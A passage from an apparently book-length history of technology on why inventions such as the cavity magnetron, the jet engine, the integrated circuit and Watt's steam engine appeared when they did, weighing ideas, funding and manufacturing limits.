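Makers of ordinary radio valves already used oxide cathodes, so a missing material had not held this step back. Megaw later described the obstacle as a vicious circle of beliefs. Engineers thought that dividing a magnetron's anode into more than four segments helped little, so they had no reason to try the larger cathodes that more segments required. With small cathodes, extra segments did work badly. Gutton broke the circle by testing anodes with six to eighteen segments over about five years. A better understanding of the magnetron could probably have shortened that search.

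By September 1940 GEC had reached 100 kilowatts in short pulses. This is not directly comparable with Randall and Boot's 400 watts, because their valve ran continuously. If a valve sends 1,000 pulses a second, each lasting a microsecond, it is on for only a thousandth of the time, so 100 kilowatts in the pulse averages 100 watts. But pulse strength matters a great deal for radar, because under the fourth-power rule a pulse 250 times stronger reaches about four times as far.

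The other major difference was production. In Britain, GEC and a second company had made 2,000 magnetrons by the end of 1941. Japan had a similar all-metal valve that year, but too little magnet material and too few factories to produce it on a large scale. Britain had also sent a magnetron to the United States in September 1940, hoping for help with manufacturing. The Americans set up the Radiation Laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to develop microwave radar, and by August 1945 it employed 3,897 people.

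Britain might have had some kind of microwave radar without Randall and Boot. Gutton's valve had no cavities but already gave a kilowatt in pulses at 16 centimetres, close to what Oliphant had asked for, and GEC would have had it in May 1940 anyway. We can only guess how long GEC would have taken to reach the cavity design by itself. Megaw had been trying since 1932 to build magnetrons with many segments and had not reached that design, although Samuel's patent had been public since the end of 1936.

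## Why did Britain and Germany build jet engines at almost the same time?

Frank Whittle, a Royal Air Force officer, and Hans von Ohain, a physicist working for the German aircraft maker Ernst Heinkel, each got a jet engine running early in 1937. Most of the money for radar came from governments whose armed forces wanted it, but both jet engines began on private money. The British Air Ministry had already turned Whittle down. Official demand therefore can't explain why the two engines came so close together.

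### An engine that has to drive its own compressor

A turbojet draws in air, compresses it and burns fuel in it. The hot gas expands through a turbine, a bladed wheel that drives the compressor through a shaft. The remaining pressure forces the gas out of a nozzle at the back, which pushes the aircraft forwards. But the compressor uses most of the power the turbine can produce. If the compressor and turbine waste too much power, none is left for the jet, and the engine can't keep running without its starter motor.

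Suppose that air enters at 15°C, the compressor raises its pressure fourfold, and the burning fuel heats it to 527°C. We can measure work by how many degrees it warms or cools the air. A perfect compressor would warm the air by 140 degrees, and a perfect turbine would cool the gas by 262 degrees as it expanded back to the starting pressure. If the real compressor has efficiency *c* and the real turbine has efficiency *t*, the surplus is

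262 × *t* − 140 / *c*.

| Efficiency of each machine | Turbine delivers | Compressor needs | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65% | 170 | 215 | −45 |
| 70% | 183 | 200 | −17 |
| 75% | 197 | 187 | +10 |
| 80% | 210 | 175 | +35 |

With a compressor and turbine that are each 70 per cent efficient, the engine can't keep itself running. At 75 per cent it can, with some power to spare, and at 80 per cent that surplus more than triples. Hotter gas also helps. At 627°C, the engine would have a small surplus even at 70 per cent efficiency. But the turbine blades spin very fast while they are hot, and under that load steel slowly stretches and eventually breaks.

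Early builders struggled to get more power from the turbine than the compressor used. Meher-Homji's *The Historical Evolution of Turbomachinery* describes a gas turbine that Sanford Moss built as a student at Cornell, whose compressor needed more power than its turbine produced. A French machine of 1905, with 25 compressor wheels, could keep itself turning but had almost no power to spare.

Proposals for aircraft were no more successful. Around 1920 W. J. Stern reported to the Air Ministry that gas turbines would not work in aircraft, but he based his figures on heavy industrial machinery and allowed about 570 kilograms for fuel pumps and gears alone. Maxime Guillaume patented a turbojet in France in 1921, but nobody could have built a working one at the time. In the United States, Buckingham's *Jet Propulsion for Airplanes* examined a jet without a turbine and found that its compressor machinery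 would be about as big and heavy as an ordinary aircraft engine.

In 1926 the British government scientist A. A. Griffith worked out a theory that treated the blades of compressors and turbines as small wings. The theory mattered for axial compressors, in which air flows along the shaft past many rows of blades. Charles Parsons had stopped making them in 1908 because badly shaped blades made them uncompetitive. But Whittle and von Ohain both relied mainly on centrifugal compressors, which fling air outwards from a spinning wheel. Cohen and Knell explain in *A Tribute to a Cambridge Engineering Student* (1996) that this type gives a useful rise in pressure however poor its aerodynamics, and that engineers already understood it from pumps. Later axial engines therefore depended on Griffith's theory more than the first jets did.

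### How Whittle made the problem easier

Engineers had dismissed the gas turbine, Whittle recalled in *The Whittle Jet Propulsion Gas Turbine* (1945), partly through a "curious tendency to take it for granted" that compressors and turbines had to be inefficient. Whittle thought they could be much better. He also saw three reasons why a jet aircraft could manage with less efficient machines than a power station could:

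- The air at high altitude is very cold, so compressing it takes less work.
- The aircraft's forward speed does some of the compressing with little loss.
- The turbine only has to drive the compressor. The rest of the expansion takes place in the nozzle, where little energy is lost.

In October 1935 the consulting engineer Mogens Bramson checked Whittle's calculations for possible investors, in a report reprinted in Engineering Case Library's *This Must Be Done!*. Bramson considered an aircraft flying at 800 kilometres an hour at a height of 21 kilometres. An engine with an 80 per cent efficient compressor and a 75 per cent efficient turbine would turn about 17 per cent of the fuel's energy into useful propulsion. If both efficiencies were only 60 per cent, the figure would still be 9 per cent, though the aircraft could not take off properly unless the blades ran hotter.

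The design also protected the blades from heat, because the gas would leave the combustion chamber at 819°C but cool to 527°C as it sped up through the passages in front of the turbine wheel. In effect, Whittle had found a use for the gas turbine that needed less from compressors and steel than earlier uses did. Griffith knew more about blades than Whittle, but wanted a complicated axial engine to turn a propeller. He advised against Whittle's scheme.

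### Who was first?

| Stage | Whittle | Von Ohain |
|---|---|---|
| Idea | Autumn 1929 | Autumn 1933 |
| Patent | January 1930 | November 1935 |
| Financial backing | March 1936 | April 1936 |
| First run on hydrogen | None | About 1 March 1937 |
| First run on liquid fuel | 12 April 1937 | Probably mid-1938 |
| First flight | 15 May 1941 | 27 August 1939 |

Accounts of von Ohain's first run differ by about six months. The National Academies' *Memorial Tributes* (2002) dates it to March 1937. The Cambridge University Engineering Department's *A Simplified Chronology of Early Turbojet Development*, compiled by Ian Whittle, dates the hydrogen run to September 1937 and the liquid-fuel run, tentatively, to March 1938.

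The best evidence comes from the Heinkel company's papers, which Koos used in *Die Entwicklung des ersten flugfähigen Strahltriebwerks der Welt* (2002). He dates the first run on hydrogen to the end of February or the beginning of March 1937, and traces the September date to Heinkel's memoirs. September is also too late because the test runs had already convinced Heinkel by 2 May, when von Ohain was proposing a flight engine to him. Von Ohain got a permanent job on 1 June.

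Von Ohain chose hydrogen because it burns very fast, so he could show that the compressor and turbine worked together before he had worked out how to burn petrol. Koos thinks the first petrol tests may have been those planned for June 1938. That fits Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Great Jet Engine Race . . . And How We Lost*, which dates the test of von Ohain's first flight engine to mid-1938. So von Ohain ran a jet engine about six weeks before Whittle, but Whittle was probably more than a year ahead in running one on a practical fuel.

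The two men did not work completely independently. The Air Ministry had not made Whittle's patent secret, and according to the Cambridge chronology, German officials bought copies in 1931 and sent them to research institutes and manufacturers. Von Ohain later said that his patent lawyer found the patent while preparing von Ohain's application, and that he had to narrow his claims. But he thought nobody was seriously working on Whittle's idea, and his own engine had a quite different layout. Unlike Goodyear's rubber samples, the patent didn't show that the invention could work.

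### A limit that few people had reached

In *The Origins of the Turbojet Revolution* (1980), the historian Edward Constant gave the best-known explanation of why several people turned to jets at this time. He argued that they were responding to a "presumptive anomaly". Existing aircraft worked well and were still improving, but aerodynamic theory implied that propellers would fail under conditions aircraft had not yet reached. A few people who knew the theory therefore began looking for a replacement before anyone needed one.

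In Bramson's example, a streamlined aircraft at 21 kilometres, where the air is a sixteenth as dense as at sea level, can fly four times as fast with the same drag. But a propeller would have to be impractically large to produce enough thrust in such thin air. High speed causes another problem, because a propeller's tip moves forwards with the aircraft while it spins. If the aircraft flies at 800 kilometres an hour (222 metres per second) and the tip spins at 250 metres per second, the tip moves through the air at about 334 metres per second, which is close to the speed of sound, where drag rises steeply.

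The jet, by contrast, was inefficient at low speed and low altitude. By Bramson's figures, Whittle's engine would turn only 4.5 per cent of its fuel's energy into useful propulsion at sea level and 200 kilometres an hour, so anyone who judged it by how aircraft flew in 1930 would have rejected it.

Whittle fits Constant's account well. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Converging Paths of Whittle and von Ohain* (2006), he argued in a student thesis that aircraft could reach 800 kilometres an hour only in the stratosphere and with a new kind of propulsion. Von Ohain fits less well. He started his work because the noise and vibration of an airliner had spoiled the beauty of flying for him, and had already begun when he calculated, by 1934, that a jet could reach the same speed.

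Constant's argument also helps to explain why the engine companies held back. The power of piston engines grew from under 350 horsepower in 1925 to over 3,500 in 1945, so their makers had little reason to give them up. Negrel (1989), in *Missed Opportunities*, blames the American national aeronautics committee's failure to develop jets on its structure and its strategy of getting the most out of existing technology. Yet the United States had most of what it needed. Moss, whose student turbine had failed, had spent years at General Electric working on superchargers that combined a turbine with a centrifugal compressor. When a Whittle engine arrived in October 1941, the company had its own version running within six months. It had Whittle's drawings, but it could hardly have moved so fast if American materials and workshops had been far behind.

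Still, anyone could read the theory, so it explains who became interested better than it explains why two engines ran in 1937.

### Six years without a backer

The timing of the funding explains the coincidence better than the timing of the ideas. Whittle had his idea four years before von Ohain, but he spent most of that lead waiting for money. His backers set up his company, Power Jets, in March 1936, and Heinkel hired von Ohain the next month. Each man had an engine running about a year later.

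After the Air Ministry refused, Whittle approached several firms in 1930, but during the Depression none wanted an expensive and doubtful project. He gave up hope of building the engine and let the patent lapse in 1935, when the renewal fee was £5. That May, two former air force officers offered to look for money. Whittle thought them extremely optimistic, but their search led to an investment bank, which initially put in £2,000. Von Ohain had a professor willing to write to Heinkel, who liked fast aircraft and new ideas. The recovery from the Depression may have helped both men, but they found backers within a month of each other largely by luck.

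By 1930, the efficiency of compressors and turbines was probably not the obstacle to building a jet engine. Bramson quotes an article of 15 January 1930, the day before Whittle filed his patent, in which the French expert Auguste Rateau wrote that engineers could count on 82 per cent for a compressor and 78 per cent for a turbine. But Rateau was writing about superchargers for diesel engines. Whittle wanted a compressor wheel to raise the pressure about fourfold, and as far as he knew nobody had exceeded two and a half times. The general view was that Whittle would be lucky to get 65 per cent efficiency. His first engine ran even though its compressor fell far short of the 80 per cent he had assumed, a figure Power Jets reached only with a much later engine, the W.2/700.

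The most persistent problem was combustion. Whittle had to burn fuel far more intensely than anyone had before, and most of the burner companies he approached in 1936 thought it impossible. His team struggled with it until October 1940, when a burner from the oil company Shell largely solved it. Nobody else needed such a burner, so waiting until 1936 brought Whittle no closer to having one. With a little money, he could have started the combustion experiments in 1930.

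Better alloys mattered most for making the engine last. Whittle's first turbine used a steel called Stayblade, and his first flight engine had blades made of another, Rex 78. Blades were still failing in 1942, when General Electric sent over some made of a stronger alloy, Hastelloy B. Soon afterwards, the British nickel alloy Nimonic 80 largely solved the problem. Germany was short of nickel, so the engineers of the Junkers Jumo 004, the first mass-produced jet engine, used aluminium-coated mild steel for many hot parts and cooled the turbine with air. Both countries had jet fighters in service in 1944, so clever design could partly make up for a missing alloy.

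A jet engine built in the early 1930s would probably have been weaker and less reliable than one built in 1937. But Whittle first ran his engine seven years after his patent, and no new material or component clearly explains most of that delay. The six-week gap between the two engines is therefore very weak evidence of how long a jet engine had been possible.

### The cost of losing an inventor, and of ignoring one

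Kings Norton wrote in *A Wrack Behind* that without Whittle the jet engine would still have come, but "much later", and that his work gave Britain a lead of two years or more. That is plausible for Britain, since according to the Cambridge chronology even the government's researchers resumed work on gas turbines because of Power Jets. But the first jet flight would still have taken place in Germany, on the same day as it did.

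Without von Ohain, the first jet flight would have come at most 21 months later, with Whittle's engine. Even without both men, Germany would probably have had a jet within a few years. Herbert Wagner had started another engine project at Junkers by 1936, and according to a comment published by IMechE, the British engineering institution, Wagner's engine owed nothing to von Ohain's. The Jumo 004 came from a separate government programme and powered a fighter in flight in July 1942, just under three years after von Ohain's engine first flew.

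Earlier support for Whittle might have gained more time than that. Bramson at first distrusted the idea of an aeroplane without a propeller, and he was rusty on the theory, but two weeks with the calculations changed his mind. If someone at the Air Ministry had done the same in 1930, Whittle might have had his £2,000 six years sooner.

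## Why did Kilby and Noyce reach the integrated circuit within months of each other?

Jack Kilby of Texas Instruments (TI) in Dallas and Robert Noyce of Fairchild Semiconductor in California share the credit for the integrated circuit, or microchip. They had less shared knowledge to work from than Whittle and von Ohain, who built their jet engines from knowledge that both could look up. Noyce's firm had a manufacturing process that Kilby knew nothing about. Kilby's and Noyce's designs also differ so much that it is hard to say whether they made the same invention.

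### Thousands of parts, joined by hand

By the 1950s, electronic circuits were becoming too complex to assemble reliably. In his Nobel lecture, *Turning Potential into Realities*, Kilby (2000) recalled that a naval destroyer had 60 vacuum tubes in 1937 and more than 3,200 in 1952. Transistors, which Bell Laboratories announced in 1948, could do the same job in much less space, but workers still had to solder each one into place.

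If one soldered joint in 10,000 is bad, a circuit with 1,000 joints has about a 90 per cent chance of working. With 10,000 joints the chance is 37 per cent, and with 50,000 it is under 1 per cent. According to IEEE Spectrum's *The Silicon Dioxide Solution*, a Bell vice-president called this problem the "tyranny of numbers".

Selling transistors individually also created extra work. In Wolff's *Oral-History:Robert N. Noyce* (1975), Noyce described how manufacturers made hundreds of transistors in neat rows on one slice of silicon and then cut them apart. Women with tweezers attached wires to them, and customers wired them back together.

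The American army, navy and air force badly wanted small, reliable electronics for missiles, and each backed a different approach. So by 1958 many engineers were trying to make a whole circuit in one piece. As with radar, shared demand explains much of the timing.

### What a circuit in one piece needs

Every component of an integrated circuit has to be made from the same semiconductor, such as silicon or germanium. Adding one kind of impurity to silicon gives it spare electrons (n-type), and adding another leaves it short of them (p-type). A transistor is a sandwich of the two types. A strip of silicon can also serve as a resistor, and a junction between the two types as a capacitor, though separately made resistors and capacitors work better.

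The components also need electrical isolation, or current will leak between them through the silicon. A junction passes current in only one direction, so two junctions back to back block it both ways.

Finally, the manufacturer has to make the connections in bulk. If someone must attach every wire by hand, the circuit is smaller but much of the old problem remains.

Four techniques eventually met these needs, once silicon was pure enough to use:

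| Technique | Origin | Who had it in January 1959 |
|---|---|---|
| Diffusion | Bell, 1954–55 | Bell and its licensees, though TI had little practice |
| Oxide masking | Bell, 1955 | Anyone who read the 1957 paper |
| Photolithography on silicon | Bell, 1955 | Bell and Fairchild, with TI about to start |
| Planar process | Fairchild, December 1957 | Fairchild |

In diffusion, a furnace drives impurities a few thousandths of a millimetre into the silicon. Oxide masking was discovered by accident. Computer History Museum's *1955* describes how gas in Carl Frosch's furnace caught fire and produced water vapour, which left a glassy layer of silicon dioxide on the wafer. Frosch and his technician Lincoln Derick found that this layer blocks impurities except where holes have been etched in it. Photolithography makes the holes by shining light through a patterned mask onto a light-sensitive coating.

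Bell taught these methods to companies that licensed its patents. Noyce attended its symposium on diffusion in January 1956, and apparently so did Kilby, who then worked at Centralab, a small Milwaukee firm. Noyce then joined the company of William Shockley, one of the transistor's inventors. According to The Electrochemical Society Interface (2007), Shockley received Frosch and Derick's paper in December 1956, nine months before publication, and shared it with his staff. In September 1957 eight of them, including Noyce and the physicist Jean Hoerni, left to found Fairchild.

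TI could read about techniques developed elsewhere, but could not necessarily use them. In Norberg's *An Interview with Jack S. Kilby* (1984), Kilby said that TI was only beginning to make diffused transistors, and that a process that worked for one wafer often failed for two.

### The oxide that Bell removed

The best silicon transistors of 1957 were *mesa* transistors, named after the flat-topped hills they resembled. The edges of their junctions were exposed, so a speck of dust could ruin them. Manufacturers etched away the oxide after diffusion because they thought it was full of impurities.

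On 1 December 1957 Hoerni proposed leaving the oxide in place. Impurities spread sideways as well as down, so the edges of the junctions end up underneath the oxide, which can protect them. Noyce signed the notebook entry as a witness. Fairchild didn't yet have the skills to build such a transistor, and it had mesa transistors to deliver to IBM. It returned to the idea about a year later, when a tap with a pencil eraser could make some of those mesa transistors fail. Hoerni had a working planar transistor in March 1959.

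Bell had had all three of the earlier techniques since 1955. By Kilby's account, it had even made flat structures the same way Fairchild did, then stripped off the oxide on purpose. A mistaken belief held engineers back, as with the magnetron's cathode, rather than a missing material or tool. The case is good evidence that one person's insight can affect the date of an invention.

Someone else could probably have done what Hoerni did, though. In the spring of 1958 Bell reported that the oxide protected the silicon beneath it, and using it to protect the junctions was a fairly short step.

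### Wires and metal strips

Kilby joined TI in May 1958 and had not earned any holiday by July, when most of his colleagues went away. TI's overheads were so high that he thought the company could compete only in semiconductors, which led him to wonder whether a whole circuit could be made from them. On 24 July he wrote down the idea of putting all the components in one chip.

On 28 August Kilby demonstrated a circuit made entirely of semiconductor components, but they were still separate. Chip History Center's *1958* gives this as the first integrated circuit, although Kilby said it was not one. To make an integrated circuit, he used germanium wafers on which TI had already formed transistors. Technicians masked parts of the wafers by hand with black wax and cut out bars about 3 by 10 millimetres. Fine wires joined the components, and the first of these circuits worked on 12 September.

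Noyce wrote his own entry on 23 January 1959, nine days after Hoerni had his proposal typed up for Fairchild's patent attorney. A planar transistor keeps its oxide, which is an excellent insulator, so Noyce saw that aluminium strips could run across the top and touch the silicon only through holes in it, and that photolithography could form all the strips at once. He also proposed isolating the components with extra junctions.

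But Noyce had no working circuit, and nobody witnessed the entry. He seems to have told few people about it until March, when TI announced Kilby's circuit and Fairchild met to discuss its response. Noyce later said he had heard only in general terms that TI was involved. If so, he had the idea independently of Kilby, though TI's announcement influenced Fairchild's decision to pursue it.

A team under Jay Last, another of Fairchild's founders, did not get four transistors and six resistors working on one planar chip until May 1960. Fairchild started selling integrated circuits in March 1961. TI had offered one for $450 a year earlier, mainly for customers to try out, and released its first serious product line later in 1961. By then TI was also using the planar process.

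Many engineers had doubted that either approach would be worthwhile. According to Kilby, fewer than one in ten transistors then worked. If failures were independent, only one in 10,000 chips with four such transistors would work. Even at Fairchild, some of the more complex early circuits yielded about one working chip for every two wafers.

### Dummer and Lehovec

The general idea predated both men's notebook entries. In May 1952 Geoffrey Dummer, of Britain's Royal Radar Establishment, suggested making electronic equipment as a solid block without connecting wires. He didn't explain how to do it, and a manufacturer he hired in 1956 failed completely. The Computer History Museum's *Who Invented the IC?* adds that Harwick Johnson of the American company RCA designed an oscillator on a single germanium chip in 1953. Kilby's first circuit was the same type of oscillator.

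Kilby thought Dummer's contractor failed partly because it used an older kind of transistor, whose layers form inside the crystal as it grows and are hard to connect. Most transistors of the time had contacts on different surfaces. Diffusion let engineers work from one side, so it is the best candidate for the constraint that set the timing of Kilby's circuit. If diffusion became generally available with Bell's symposium, Kilby's circuit came a little over two and a half years later.

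The planar process set the timing of Noyce's design, but the delay between the two is harder to state because it depends on the starting point. Noyce had his idea nine days after Hoerni's typed disclosure of the process, but nearly fourteen months after Hoerni's notebook entry, which Noyce had witnessed. Hoerni's first planar transistor did not work until after Noyce had the idea.

The clearest case of simultaneous invention here is the method of electrically isolating components on a chip. Kurt Lehovec of Sprague Electric thought of using p-n junctions for this in late 1958, shortly before Noyce, and applied for a patent in April 1959. Fairchild lost its competing patent claim to Lehovec. Noyce said that any semiconductor physicist who worked on the problem would have reached the same answer, and the record supports this.

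### How the patent dispute ended

Kilby applied for his patent on 6 February 1959 and Noyce on 30 July. Noyce received his in 1961, three years before Kilby, and their companies fought over who had invented the connections.

Kilby's drawings showed gold wires passing through the air, but a short passage in his application suggested covering the wafer with silicon oxide, except at the contacts, and having gold "laid down" on top. Noyce's patent claimed metal "adherent" to the oxide. The patent office's board ruled for Kilby on most of the disputed claims, but an appeal court reversed that decision in 1969. Judge Almond reasoned in *Robert N. Noyce, Appellant, v. Jack St. Clair Kilby, Appellee* (1970) that one can lay something down without making it stick, so Kilby's words did not necessarily describe Noyce's invention.

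The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 1970. According to IEEE Spectrum's *July 1958*, the result made no practical difference, because the companies had agreed in 1966 to share licences. Computer History Museum's *1959* reports that the settlement included a net payment to Fairchild. Kilby kept his claim to combining components in one piece of semiconductor, and Noyce said nobody could legally make an integrated circuit without both patents.

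### One invention or two?

Kilby disliked hearing Noyce called a co-inventor. He considered the planar process a worthwhile improvement, but didn't see why it should "restart the clock" when later improvements had not. Noyce replied, in effect, that people already knew a one-piece circuit was desirable, and the question was whether anyone could make one commercially. As far as he knew, nobody had used Kilby's method economically.

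The gap depends on which of them we follow:

| What counts as the invention | First | Second | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposing a circuit in one solid block | Dummer, May 1952 | Kilby, July 1958 | 6 years |
| Writing down a way to make one | Kilby, July 1958 | Noyce, January 1959 | 6 months |
| A working circuit | Kilby, September 1958 | Last's team, May 1960 | 20 months |
| Isolation by junctions | Lehovec, late 1958 | Noyce, January 1959 | A few months at most |
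| Metal connections over oxide | Noyce, 23 January 1959 | Kilby, 6 February 1959, if his passage counts | 2 weeks, or no second inventor |

The usual answer of six months is reasonable for the general idea, but for the connections the gap is either the shortest in the table or doesn't exist. The court ruled only on whether Kilby's text necessarily disclosed metal that sticks to the oxide, not on what Kilby had in mind, so its ruling can't settle which. Even on a generous reading, Kilby wrote only a few lines suggesting an alternative to wires, while Noyce built his whole design around it.

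By a strict test of sameness, Noyce repeated Kilby's main idea and added a second invention that made it practical. The two patents were legally complementary because Kilby was first with the part they shared.

### A process that only one firm had

Noyce called his step a "minor extension" of work already under way at Fairchild. It would not have been minor at TI, because Kilby didn't know about the planar process. In January 1959, only Fairchild had the last prerequisite for a planar chip. A list of prerequisites therefore has to record who had each one as well as when it first existed.

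Fairchild's advantage didn't last long. The company began selling planar transistors in April 1960, and TI started using the process the same year, before the two companies had completed a licence. Noyce believed that without Fairchild the invention would soon have arisen elsewhere, as "an idea whose time had come". This is plausible for the metal connections from 1960 onwards, since several companies wanted such a circuit and could now examine a transistor with the oxide still on it. Without Noyce, the invention might have come a year or two later, and the delay would probably have been shorter if one of his colleagues had seen the same possibility.

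Without Kilby, Noyce would still have written his notebook entry, but Fairchild might have taken some months longer to act on it. Losing Hoerni could easily have delayed the integrated circuit more than losing Kilby or Noyce. His planar process made both the flat transistor and Noyce's connections possible, and Bell's engineers had spent several years removing the oxide layer it depended on.

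## How do precision, materials and instruments hold inventions back?

Fairchild's lead in integrated circuits came from a manufacturing process, and manufacturing limits often hold inventions back. Somebody knows what to build, but no workshop can make a part accurately enough, or no chemist can make a material pure enough. The lack of powerful enough valves delayed short-wave radar, and early jet engines wore out quickly until metallurgists had better alloys. Cases like these are the best support for the view that prerequisites set the date of an invention, because historians can often measure the shortfall. But these measurements also show that some famous constraints were weaker than people think.

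### Watt's leaking cylinder

James Watt had the idea for his steam engine in 1765. Thomas Newcomen had introduced the older type in 1712. In Newcomen's engine, steam filled a cylinder below a piston, a jet of cold water condensed it, and the air outside pushed the piston down. The water cooled the cylinder at every stroke, so much of the next charge of steam went into reheating it. Watt condensed the steam in a separate vessel so that the cylinder could stay hot.

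Newcomen's engines, in use for half a century before Watt's, worked with badly made cylinders because a layer of water on top of the piston sealed the gaps. Watt couldn't use water because it would have cooled the cylinder. His engine was much more efficient in principle, but it needed a more accurately made cylinder than Newcomen's. He tried sealing the piston with tallow, but it soon leaked out through the gaps. He then thickened the tallow with graphite dust, but the dust wore the metal away. One of his trial cylinders, 18 inches across, was reportedly three-eighths of an inch (about 2%) wider in one direction than the other.

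The engineer John Smeaton had the best boring machine of the time, at the Carron ironworks in Scotland. According to the Science Museum Group's *Working model of Smeaton's boring mill, 1770*, its cutting head sat on a bar supported only at the driving end. The head's weight made it cut mainly along the bottom of the cylinder. Only the rough casting guided it, so it followed the casting's faults. Workmen bored each cylinder four times, giving it a quarter turn between cuts, which helped a little.

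Around 1775 the ironmaster John Wilkinson ran a straight bar through the cylinder and supported it at both ends. The cutter slid along this bar, so the bore followed the straight bar instead of the shape of the casting. Watt told Smeaton that he could now promise a 72-inch cylinder with an error no greater than the thickness of a thin sixpence, which is less than a millimetre, or roughly one part in two thousand. According to the Science Museum Group's *Model, scale 1:12 of Bersham boring mill 1775*, all of Watt's early cylinders came from this mill.

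Wilkinson already had a cannon-boring business, and History of Information traces the cylinder mill to his 1774 patent for casting and boring guns. The cylinder mill can't have been identical to the gun-boring machine, because a boring bar can't pass through a gun that is closed at one end. But the skills and the customers came from the arms trade, and Watt could have done little to make either develop sooner.

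Imprecise boring and a lack of money both seem to have delayed Watt's engine. His first commercial engines started work in 1776, about a year after Wilkinson's mill. But he had spent much of the eleven years between his idea and those engines earning a living as a surveyor, and his first backer, John Roebuck, went bankrupt in 1773. The Science Museum Group's *Cast iron boring bar and boring head* says the success of Watt's business would have been in doubt without the mill. That seems right, but an earlier mill might have saved Watt only a few years unless someone had also paid him to use it.

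The boring mill itself fits the argument less well. Smeaton already had a waterwheel, gears, cutters and an iron bar. Making a long bar stiff and straight enough was surely hard, but the main improvement was to support the bar at its far end. Somebody might therefore have made Watt's cylinder years earlier by thinking harder about boring machines, although thinking harder about steam engines would not have been enough.

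### Did Babbage need better metalwork?

Precision is also the usual explanation for the failure of Charles Babbage's calculating engines, and here it is probably wrong.

Babbage wanted to get rid of the errors in printed mathematical tables. His Difference Engine worked by repeated addition. The squares 1, 4, 9, 16 and 25, for example, are 3, 5, 7 and 9 apart, and each gap is 2 larger than the last. To find the next square, the machine adds 2 to 9 to get 11, then adds 11 to 25 to get 36. Toothed wheels held the digits. When a wheel passed nine, it had to move its neighbour on by one, so when the engine added 1 to a row of nines, every wheel in the row had to carry correctly.

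The British government paid for the first engine, which needed about 25,000 parts. Babbage's engineer, Joseph Clement, had made about 12,000 when the work stopped in 1833, after a quarrel over the cost of moving his workshop. By then the project had cost £17,470, enough to buy 22 steam locomotives at the 1831 price given in Swade's *Redeeming Charles Babbage's Mechanical Computer*.

Doron Swade, a curator at London's Science Museum, led an attempt to find out whether Babbage's machines could have worked. Two of his colleagues measured surviving parts of the first engine and found that Clement, who made them, could repeat a part to within 1.5 to 2 thousandths of an inch (about 0.04 to 0.05 millimetres), roughly twenty times finer than Watt's sixpence.

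The museum then built Difference Engine No. 2, which Babbage had designed between 1847 and 1849. Its team used modern machines but aimed for a precision that Clement could have matched. The engine completed its first full calculation on 29 November 1991, and the museum added the printer in 2002. The Computer History Museum's *A Modern Sequel* concludes that achievable precision was "not a limiting consideration" in Babbage's failures.

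The experiment shows that a Victorian workshop could have made any one of the parts well enough, but it is weaker evidence that anyone could have afforded to make thousands of them. Swade had expected parts from computer-controlled machines to be interchangeable, but his engineers had to hand-adjust many of them by a few thousandths of an inch, especially in the carrying mechanism. The engine jammed for months after assembly. The drawings also had mistakes. The carrying mechanism could not work as Babbage drew it, so the museum reversed some parts.

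At the rate Clement was spending, all 25,000 parts of the first engine would have cost about £36,000. That estimate is probably too high, since the early money also paid for design and special tools. Even so, the cost of precise parts did hold Babbage back, and he might have got further if they had been cheaper. Weissberger, in *Charles Babbage, 'Irascible Genius,' and the First Computer*, reports a 2008 lecture in which Swade also blamed muddled finances, changes of government and Babbage's habit of being rude to people whose help he needed.

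Better design could reduce the cost. Babbage's Difference Engine No. 2 needed about a third as many parts as his first engine, though it worked to ten more digits. In Sweden, Georg and Edvard Scheutz, who had read about Babbage's work, finished a smaller engine in 1843. It had a wooden frame, and they built it with hand tools and a primitive lathe. They demonstrated it successfully to the Royal Academy. Babbage could quite possibly have built a similar machine in the 1820s if he had been willing to settle for one.

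### Dirty crystals, leaky pumps and heavy engines

The transistor, the light bulb and the aeroplane were each delayed partly because inventors could not yet buy a material or component they needed.

Julius Lilienfeld's 1926 patent, which Potter counted as an early parallel to the transistor, describes a thin film of semiconductor with a metal electrode beside it. A voltage on the electrode creates an electric field that changes the number of mobile charges in the film, and so changes the current through it. The idea was sound, but impurities would have swamped the effect.

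Germanium shows how pure a semiconductor has to be. At room temperature, heat frees about one electron for every two billion atoms in a perfectly pure crystal. Each phosphorus atom adds roughly one more, so if one atom in a hundred million is phosphorus, the impurity supplies nearly twenty times as many free electrons as the germanium does. The electrode can add or remove only a limited number of charges, so in an impure film it barely changes the total. Chemists in the 1920s couldn't make semiconductors nearly pure enough. Much of the improvement came during the Second World War, when American laboratories purified germanium and silicon for radar detectors. Bell Laboratories used germanium of this kind in the first working transistor, in December 1947.

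Besides impure crystals, Lilienfeld's design faced a problem at the crystal's surface. In 1945 William Shockley at Bell tried a similar device, with better material than Lilienfeld could have had, and still detected no effect. His colleague John Bardeen suggested that electrons trapped at the surface were shielding the interior from the field. The 1947 transistor avoided this problem by injecting charges into the crystal through a fine metal contact. Lilienfeld's design needed a clean surface, and it first worked well around 1960, about thirteen years later, after Bell's engineers had learnt to grow a clean oxide on silicon.

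The lack of a good enough vacuum pump delayed the light bulb. A hot carbon filament burns away if oxygen reaches it. Joseph Swan was experimenting with carbon filaments in England by 1860, but he couldn't get enough air out of the bulb, and he put the work aside. In 1865 the chemist Hermann Sprengel described a pump that used mercury instead of a piston. Drops of mercury fall down a narrow tube, trapping air between them and carrying it out at the bottom. A good piston pump left roughly a thousandth of the air in a vessel, while a Sprengel pump could leave about a millionth.

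Swan and Edison both used pumps of this type for their successful lamps of 1879. The lack of such a pump helps explain why Swan failed in 1860. But the pump was fourteen years old by 1879, so its invention is a weaker explanation for why he and Edison succeeded at the same time. Dynamos also mattered, as they did for aluminium, because practical ones arrived in the 1870s and gave people a reason to try again. The inventors also had to learn how to use the pump. Hot carbon releases trapped gas, which spoils the vacuum, so they ran current through the filament while still pumping.

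The aeroplane needed an engine that was light for its power. Gottlieb Daimler's petrol engine of 1885 weighed roughly 50 kilograms or more per horsepower. The Wright brothers' 1903 engine weighed about 80 kilograms and gave about 12 horsepower, or about 7 kilograms per horsepower. *Ideas Behind Their Time* estimates that a good enough engine existed by about 1880. This is therefore hard to believe of petrol engines, but more plausible for steam engines, which powered Samuel Langley's unmanned models in 1896.

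Engine makers had improved petrol engines mainly for cars, but the Wrights couldn't find a car maker to supply the engine they wanted. Their mechanic, Charlie Taylor, built one in about six weeks, with a crankcase made of aluminium, which Hall's process had made cheap. Langley had a far better engine, which produced 52 horsepower and weighed under 2 kilograms per horsepower, but his full-sized aircraft still crashed twice in 1903.

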